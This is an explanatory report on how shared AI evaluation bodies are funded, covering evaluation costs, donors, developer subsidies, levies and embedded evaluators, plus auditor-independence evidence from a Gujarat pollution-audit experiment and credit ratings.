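# How to fund shared AI evaluation bodies, from developer subsidy to self-funding

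## What is a shared AI evaluation body, and what would it mean for one to fund itself?

A shared AI evaluation body is an institution that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for several governments or firms, which govern it together or rely on its results. Such bodies often start with help from private donors or from developers, the companies that build the AI models it tests. These sponsors can usually stop giving when they like. A body is self-funding when its participants' agreed dues and its own income cover its core costs, meaning what it must spend each year to keep doing its basic work.

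### What an AI evaluation involves

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. An evaluator starts with a question, such as whether a model could help a novice break into a computer network. It then builds proxy tasks, runs the model on them, scores the outputs and reports the result with its uncertainty. Some evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Others use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

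A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator chooses to test it. The British government's AI Security Institute summarized talks among ten national and regional institutes in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which distinguishes testing a model at its best from testing it as ordinary users would encounter it. Two competent teams can therefore get different scores for the same model.

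Evaluation needs computing power, test data, scoring tools, skilled staff and access to the model. Developers control that access, so they largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues also hold that a finding applies only to the version tested, so an updated model must be evaluated again. Evaluators therefore face new testing costs with every release.

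### Why governments or firms would share an evaluator

The general case for pooling is older than the current institutes. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford blueprint by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposed a research institute that governments would fund jointly. It argued that partners share fixed costs, gain access to scarce specialists and expensive computing, and avoid building the same capacity twice. Its extreme example was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose Large Hadron Collider cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build. The comparison fits AI evaluation in that several countries can use the same staff and tools at little extra cost. It fits less well on timing, because a collider is one huge purchase that lasts for decades, while an evaluator has to keep testing new models.

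Even rich countries' evaluation institutes are short of resources. In 2026, France's national institute published advice on what to test first when time, computing, access and expertise are limited. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside organisations that tested for such risks, though it described the list as non-exhaustive. It criticised badly allocated effort and barriers to sharing knowledge, and proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators to act as an intermediary. A shared body would also reduce the number of access agreements needed. Ten governments negotiating separately with six developers would need 60 agreements, but only 16 if all of them dealt with one body.

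A single accepted set of results would also make it harder for a developer to quote only the national test that gave it the best results. But everyone who relies on one evaluator is exposed to its mistakes, while separate teams may catch each other's. To address part of this problem, Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for repeating tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

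### The free-rider problem

Published results are close to what economists call a public good, because one government's use of a report doesn't use it up for others, and nobody can easily stop those who haven't paid from reading it. Each potential payer therefore has a reason to free ride by letting the others pay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of testing costs 10 million and that ten governments would each gain 3 million from reading the results. No government would buy the tests alone, but if all ten split the cost equally, each comes out 2 million ahead. But a government that lets the other nine pay comes out 3 million ahead. The testing can continue with as few as four payers, who would each pay 2.5 million and still come out slightly ahead. With only three, each would pay more than it gains, and the testing would stop. Each government would therefore prefer to be one of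 the six that don't pay.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that states should fund evaluation as they fund other measurement infrastructure, and protect it by law from the organisations whose systems it tests. Within one country, the government can pay for this through taxes. No authority can tax across countries, so the free-rider problem returns among governments.

Evaluation results are only partly a public good, so a shared body can reserve some benefits for those who pay, such as a say over what to test next, staff training or the full technical findings. Some secrecy is necessary anyway. In a 2026 paper for other evaluators, Canada's institute argued for being open about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards. A body should still limit what it reserves for payers, because a warning about a dangerous model is most useful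 when every affected government has it.

### Four forms

The oldest working arrangement among governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after talks in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members have published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading them also ran the models. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open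 questions in AI measurement* announced the Network's first guide to good practice.

A network does not need a common budget. Each institute can pay for its staff and computing with money from its own government, and neither the December 2025 nor the July 2026 announcement mentions a joint fund. Separate funding makes a network quick to set up and hard for any one funder to close, but work that every member wants and none wants to pay for may go undone.

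A treaty-type organisation would have a founding agreement between states, its own staff and, normally, mandatory contributions from members. For AI evaluation, this form is still a proposal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body.

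Industry-financed bodies get their money from the firms they oversee. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms and works under a federal regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body on this pattern and suggested that the leading AI companies fund it (Fortune, 2026). By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight and start by the end of the year or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The working group had not fixed the membership rules and was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself, so it was unclear whether it would be an evaluation body at all (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

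Finally, a nonprofit evaluator with no member governments can become a shared body when many firms and agencies come to rely on its findings. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which plans to rate AI apps by their risks to children, is a recent attempt. Mediafax's *Hillary Clinton și Ursula von der Leyen susțin controlul riscurilor AI* reported that its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that its organisers insist funders will have no influence on the ratings. Such an evaluator can start quickly, but its users have no obligations to it.

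### Where the money comes from, and who can stop it

An evaluation body's legal form does not determine how it is funded. A treaty organisation can rely on donations, and a nonprofit can charge fees. The body's independence depends more on who can cut off each source of funding than on its legal form.

| Source | Who provides it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Each member, under an agreed formula | A member that leaves or defaults, or the members together if they change the formula |
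| Voluntary contribution | A member or other backer, by choice | The giver, at will |
| Levy | Firms, under a compulsory rule | The legislature or authority behind the rule, but no single firm |
| Donation | A foundation, company or individual | The donor, at the latest when the promised sum runs out |
| In-kind contribution | A supplier of computing credits, model access, staff or other goods and services | The supplier, and sometimes the supplier's government |
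| Earned income | Buyers of tests, certificates, training or licences | Each buyer |

Funders can also keep giving money but earmark it, which means the recipient can spend it only on a stated purpose. A body can therefore have plenty of money and still be unable to pay for the test it thinks most urgent.

How long funding is committed also matters. When Adan and colleagues coded who controlled the resources behind evaluation projects, they counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the donor could not withdraw it at will. They counted a provider's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, a three-year grant is safer than credits of the same value, but neither guarantees support in the fourth year.

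In-kind help is common in this field. Organisations join the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI consortium by contributing expertise, products, data or models, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and have nearly the same access as an employee.

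Of everything developers contribute to an evaluation body, access to their models is the hardest to replace. A body that covered all its costs from its own income could still have no models to test. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Press reports in September 2026 said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. The following month, a British minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

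### Two senses of self-funding

People use "self-funding" for two arrangements. In the first, members pay dues set by a formula, and the total covers the body's core costs. The body doesn't have to please customers, but it depends on governments or firms continuing to pay what the formula requires. In the second, the body sells services. This requires no treaty, but the body has to offer what buyers want, and if the buyers are the developers it tests, it has a commercial reason to go easy on them.

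Many bodies would mix the two, and one ratio measures how close each is to funding itself. The ratio is the sum of the body's dues, any levy that the law assigns to it and its net income from services (after the cost of providing them), divided by its core costs. A body is self-funding if the ratio is at least 1.

The denominator should include the value of in-kind help that the core work depends on. For example, a hypothetical body might spend 16 million a year in cash on core work and run its tests on donated computing credits worth another 4 million. If it collects 10 million in dues and nets 3 million from services, it is 81 per cent self-funding when only cash costs are counted, but 65 per cent when the credits are included. The supplier could also stop the testing by withdrawing the credits.

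A body that starts on a sponsor's money can move toward funding itself through a graduated cost-sharing schedule, an agreed timetable for gradually shifting the cost from the sponsor to the participants.

### Why a levy is not a subsidy

A developer subsidy is money, computing credits, staff or other help that a developer chooses to give an evaluator. The developer sets the amount and can withdraw it after an unwelcome finding, and the evaluator knows this even if nobody makes a threat. Developers also pay for a compulsory levy, but it differs from a subsidy because they owe the same amount whether the evaluator's report is good or bad.

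The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, shows how this works. Federal law requires companies and brokers to pay it a fee, and those that don't pay face legal action. Kalkar and colleagues compare it with the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by the social media company Meta on what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for that board. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

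The name of a charge doesn't reliably show what kind of charge it is. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body that would judge who controls AI laboratories but would not test models. It calls its charge on participating laboratories a "levy", but the charge is closer to a membership fee, because a laboratory could avoid it by not taking part and the body would dissolve if none had joined after two years.

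A levy does not rule out capture, where a body's choices or findings serve those who fund it or those it examines over those it was set up to serve. Developers can still lobby the legislature that sets the rate, or press for a say over which evaluator gets the work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore combine the compulsory fee with a pooled fund, which collects the money from all the companies and chooses and pays the evaluators. An international body has no power to tax, so its member governments would have to impose the levy at home and pass on the proceeds. Each government could then stop its contribution.

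### Whether any body has made the move

As of early December 2026, no shared AI evaluation body is known to have moved from developer subsidy to self-funding. The International Network has no known common budget, and its members are public institutes. The industry authority was only a plan when the press described it in September, and the 21 governments had called only for a possible body. Nonprofits in the field still rely on donations. By its launch in January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for outside audits, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, toward a hoped-for $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

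Rule-based funding also lacks the institutions to run it. Kalkar and colleagues noted in November 2026 that many of the bodies their scheme needs, including the fund administrator, do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a new institution to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement given the British institute's work, though that work also needs the developers' consent. Evidence about moving from developer subsidy to self-funding has to come from older institutions in other fields, few of which had to ask the firms they examined for access to what they were testing.

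## What does AI evaluation cost, and who pays for it now?

Developers run and pay for most published AI evaluations. Outside evaluators rely mainly on donations, with smaller sums from governments and a good deal of free computing from developers. There seems to be no published total for the whole field, so anyone planning a shared body has to piece together a figure from individual budgets and check it against what older international organisations spend.

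### Most published evaluations are internal

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and how the developer tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier (most advanced) models to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. About 166 came from outside, slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appear on different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

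The paper also compared the concentration of funding with what would be expected if money reached evaluators at random. Actual funding was more concentrated, by a statistically significant margin, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly. But donors specialise, so almost any real field would differ from chance. The result is good evidence that a few funders matter a lot, though it doesn't measure how much testing would stop if one of them left.

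The 68 per cent is a share of evaluations, not of money, so a quick automated benchmark counts as much as an investigation lasting months. It also depends on disclosure, as the paper acknowledges, because the mapping can include only evaluations that developers chose to cite and funders that were named. Developers may leave embarrassing internal tests out of system cards, which would make the true internal share higher. Unreported government testing would make it lower, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on such testing is uncommon and limited.

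The outside sector is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated from public information that only a few hundred people work full time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government-backed institutes. Ordinary computer-security auditing is a far more mature business, and some leading developers already buy it.

### Donations and investment

METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, says it is funded by donations. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that in 2024 committed about $38 million to METR and RAND, a much larger research organisation. RAND (2024) said the money would pay for shared testing tools and for evaluating each new generation of frontier models before release. METR reportedly received about $71 million in commitments over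 six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. A commitment can cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly has much more to spend than it did.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes (posting as elizabethbarnes), once wrote that it was open to donations from them if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

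Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds difficult mathematics tests, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The sums listed since 2022 total about $50 million, about 96 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. These figures leave out smaller gifts, one grant with no stated amount and Epoch AI's paid work, but they still suggest that Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor.

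The same foundation, Coefficient Giving, supports other evaluation organisations. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2.18 million for Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. The backers of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) include Coefficient Giving, other donors and an AI insurance company with a commercial interest in audits. A change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could hurt several organisations in the same year.

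According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), AVERI's $13 million budget target would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI does no audits itself, so this figure should include little of what an evaluator would spend on computing.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, raises money from donations and sales. On the donation site Manifund, it set a one-year funding target of $11 million and said that about 20 per cent of its funding was earned revenue. It planned to spend 60 per cent of the new money on expanding its research, including hiring engineers and increasing its computing budget tenfold. Another 15 per cent, or $1.65 million if it met the target, would go to evaluating model releases and risks of acute public concern. A donor to an evaluator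 may therefore be paying mostly for methods and tools, which other evaluators can use but don't by themselves produce findings about new models.

Apollo Research has moved furthest from relying on donations. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y supplied its first round of capital, and a separate product team now develops software for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropic donors still fund part of its research and governance work. Investors, unlike donors, normally expect a return, and some of the most likely customers for this software are the companies whose models Apollo evaluates.

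### Government money

The two best-known public payers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) gave their budgets as £100 million (about $132 million) and $10 million respectively, when both still had "safety" in their names. These figures are two years old, and Curl does not say what period they cover, so they are a poor guide to either institute's current annual spending. They also don't measure the difference in testing because, as Curl noted, the British institute did everything from setting standards to awarding research grants, while the American one concentrated on evaluating models.

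Governments also pay nonprofits. METR lists the British institute among its supporters and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law. Transluce has also worked as a contractor for that office.

Private money sometimes pays for a government's testing, too. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described a $200,000 grant for Apart Research to run manipulation evaluations for the European AI Office over six months. It also described a grant to FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, for evaluations that FAR.AI was developing for a consortium of the same office. In such cases, the public authority's budget understates the cost of the evaluations it receives.

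Developers can also subsidize government-run funds. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the British institute created to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. The money was for research, not evaluations.

### What developers contribute

Some evaluators sell work directly to developers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its past or present clients, for work ranging from building a benchmark to evaluating models. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise the clients, and that it puts any profit into public research. FAR.AI's policy, *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of its annual total.

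The marketing firm Stan Ventures reported that OpenAI compensates outside testers with funding or subsidised computing, and that the compensation never depends on whether the results are favourable.

Much of the help never appears as income. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models. Without a value for the free tokens, it's impossible to work out what share of METR's real costs donors, governments and developers each cover.

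### New demand in late 2026

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that set out four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

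The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract for very little work. The word "hire" also suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the funding of these outside evaluators as an open question. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and asked who would pay for the work.

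In November, OpenAI agreed to have Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord.

Transluce has the clearest payment terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, while OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce therefore has to pay salaries from its other income. METR's general policy also rules out fees, but not free computing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI is supplying the tools and computing for the pilot's first stage.

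It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays fees to Apollo or Goodfire. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

These are small engagements. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that safety researchers say the access falls well short of the "employee-like" access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships, and it plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. If Transluce keeps refusing payment, its other funders will have to pay for the longer assessment.

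Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Here too, the host provides facilities but does not pay salaries.

More money will not immediately produce more evaluators. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes had earlier written that fundraising limited METR's recruitment because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Six companies looking for auditors before the same deadline will draw on a workforce of a few hundred people, who can also choose to work for a developer.

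### Which cost range fits a testing body

Curl sorted 20 international organisations into six functions and reviewed their budgets to estimate what a new one for AI would cost, depending on its job. The budgets ran from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research, to the $3 billion that member states spend each year on the International Space Station.

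| Function | Curl's annual range | What a testing body might do under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Publish and compare findings |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | Help governments agree on common rules |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Inspect developers and act on breaches |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Respond to major incidents |
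| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Build large models or computing facilities |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Give poorer members AI services or infrastructure |

Testing is not one of the six, but a body that runs evaluations and reports its findings lies between the first and third rows. It needs more funding than the IPCC, which relies on volunteers and publishes its main reports five to seven years apart. Curl expected an AI counterpart to update its reports more often and to pay its experts. A testing body needs less funding than a full inspectorate, which would also have to check many sites, handle disputes and enforce the rules.

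Most of the money in the billion-dollar rows would pay for building things, so those rows are the wrong comparison for evaluation costs. Curl noted that research on AI risks often needs only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, not enough to train one from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that builds its own models, was spending about $30 million a year on computing in 2024.

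A reasonable starting range for a testing body is therefore the top of the consensus range and the bottom of the enforcement range, or very roughly $30 million to $100 million a year. This is a judgement, since each of Curl's ranges spans a factor of ten and Curl called existing organisations imperfect proxies for an AI body. The ranges are more useful for ruling out a budget of $2 million or $2 billion than for choosing between $40 million and $80 million.

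### An example body costing $40 million a year

Later calculations in this report use a hypothetical evaluation body with an invented core cost of $40 million a year.

| Item | Assumed annual cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 staff at $350,000 each | $21 million | 52.5% |
| Computing and model use | $10 million | 25% |
| Secure facilities | $5 million | 12.5% |
| Administration | $4 million | 10% |
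| **Total** | **$40 million** | **100%** |

The $350,000 is the full cost of employing someone, including taxes and benefits. Administration raises this to about $417,000 per person. AVERI's target is about 11 per cent higher per person, even though AVERI doesn't run tests. The example's staff costs may therefore be a little low, particularly if the body has to compete for staff with developers in San Francisco or London.

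ITPro reported that OpenAI researchers spend around $600 a day each on tokens. At that rate, tokens for sixty people would cost $9 million over a year of 250 working days, close to the $10 million assumed for computing. But ITPro also reported that some researchers use more than $7,000 a day. If only ten of the body's staff used that much, their tokens would cost $17.5 million a year, more than the whole computing budget. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI's figure reflects a surge in AI-assisted programming, while an evaluator might run the same test thousands of times.

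The estimates for facilities and administration are weaker. Secure facilities could cost much less than $5 million if developers provided protected rooms on their own sites, or could cost more if the body had to store unreleased models itself. Transluce planned to spend 5 per cent of its new money on overheads, half the share assumed here, but it doesn't have to organise meetings of member governments or negotiate with their treasuries.

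At $40 million, the body would cost four times the 2024 figure for the American institute and slightly more than the whole Audacious Project commitment to METR and RAND. Curl roughly estimates that an AI body could earn $10 million a year in audit fees, which would cover a quarter of that cost. If "a few hundred" specialists means 300, the body's 60 staff would equal a fifth of the present workforce.

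Embedded evaluation could occupy most of the body's 60 people if it became normal. If each of the six companies in the accord hosted a team of six all year, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the work would take 36 people and cost $12.6 million in staff alone. That would leave 24 people to design new tests, examine models from other developers, write reports and run the organisation.

### Which costs rise as models improve

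Computing is likely to be the fastest-growing cost. A more capable model can work on longer tasks, and each attempt then uses more tokens. Evaluators also have to repeat attempts, because a model may fail a task several times before it succeeds. Falling token prices offset some of this growth. If a body used three times as many tokens each year and the price fell by a third each year, its bill would still double annually.

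Longer tasks also raise staff costs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. In November 2026, METR reported that the doubling was much faster, about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

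To find out how long a task takes a person, an evaluator has to pay people to do it. In a hypothetical example, paying three people $100 an hour each to do every task would cost $30,000 for a hundred one-hour tasks and $810,000 for a hundred 27-hour tasks.

The cost of secure facilities would probably rise in steps. A body might use the same protected rooms for two years, then need an expensive upgrade before a developer would let it test the next model. Open Philanthropy warned that growing security requirements would make outside access to models harder, and called for better technical infrastructure to preserve independent scrutiny. Administrative costs depend mostly on the number of staff and members, so better models need not change them much.

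A simple projection shows how quickly the balance could shift. If staff costs rise by 10 per cent a year, the computing bill doubles each year and the other two items stay the same, the annual cost in millions of dollars after *t* years is:

21 × 1.1^*t* + 10 × 2^*t* + 9

The total rises from $40 million to $52.1 million after one year and $74.4 million after two, and computing grows from 25 per cent of the budget to 54 per cent. These growth rates are invented. A body could slow the increase by testing fewer models or running fewer attempts, but its findings would be weaker.

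Computing is also what developers can most easily give away, since many of the tokens come from their own models. If developers covered the computing with free credits and members paid for everything else in the projection, after two years developers would be supplying $40 million in credits and members would be paying $34.4 million.

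## Does it matter if developers pay for their own evaluation?

It matters, mainly because a developer that pays an evaluator can usually also choose and replace it. Evidence from pollution auditing shows that auditors go easy on firms that hire and pay them, and that a different arrangement can prevent most of this. Evidence from AI is much thinner, but it suggests that developers can influence evaluators by controlling their access, even without paying them.

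### How bad news can cost an evaluator

Suppose a developer chooses and pays one of several competing evaluators. The developer also decides which models, records and staff the evaluator can access, and whether to hire it again. An evaluator that reports a serious flaw may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival.

The evaluator can give in to that pressure without lying. It can pick an easier test, make fewer attempts or describe a worrying result in milder words. Scores depend so heavily on the test method that outsiders would struggle to tell such choices from honest judgement. Even if no evaluator ever changes a finding, developers may keep rehiring those whose sincere opinions are favourable, so that strict evaluators lose business and lenient ones grow.

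In a hypothetical case, an evaluator makes $3 million a year from one developer, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a favourable report and a 60 per cent chance after a damaging one. An honest but damaging report therefore costs it an average of $900,000 in the following year. Softening the report carries a 5 per cent risk of exposure, which would cost it $10 million in other business, or $500,000 on average, so the evaluator makes more money by softening it. That would change if rechecks by someone else raised the risk of exposure to 20 per cent, because the average loss would then be $2 million, or if the report had no effect on renewal.

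| Developer's power | How it can affect findings | Does it remain if the evaluator takes no money? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Lenient evaluators get more work | Yes |
| Paying the evaluator | The evaluator has income to lose | No |
| Controlling access | The evaluator may never see the worst problems | Yes |
| Deciding on renewal | Bad news may end the relationship | Yes, but the evaluator loses access and not income |

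Paying an evaluator gives a developer power over it only through the risk of losing that income. If the developer had to pay a fixed fee and someone else chose the evaluator, the developer would have little financial power over the findings. It could still have a lot of power without paying anything if the evaluator needed its permission to return for another evaluation.

### The Gujarat experiment

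The best causal evidence comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant in the study normally hired and paid its own auditor.

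The rules for auditors were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

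The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant a random auditor, paid from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

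Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. About 29 per cent of the audit readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

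Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average effect was partly due to extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

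The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep picking lenient ones. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover real sampling, and without rechecks a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a better report.

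Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, which began a year after the other changes. When accuracy pay started, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The experiment also paid auditors with money the researchers had raised, so it did not test a pooled fund supplied by the examined firms, a remedy discussed in the next section.

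Developers that choose their own evaluators are in much the same position as Gujarat's plants were. But pollution is easier to recheck. A second team can sample the same chimney a week later with the same instruments. Someone rechecking an AI evaluation needs access to the same version of the model, and must then decide whether a different score reflects dishonesty or just a different method. Gujarat also had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, a law requiring plants to submit audits, and a regulator that punished violations. The year before, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants. Frontier developers usually admit outside evaluators voluntarily, and far fewer qualified evaluators are available to assign at random.

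Gujarat's experience is also a reason not to rely on certificates, because Gujarat certified its auditors and false reports were still common. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which would also have the state certify independent organisations, in this case to test frontier models by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

### Credit ratings and Enron

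Many companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt resold to investors. The agency's internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

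Neither study could randomly assign who paid, so other differences between the companies or teams may explain part of the results. The results still agree with the Gujarat findings, and they come from a market where agencies have valuable reputations to protect.

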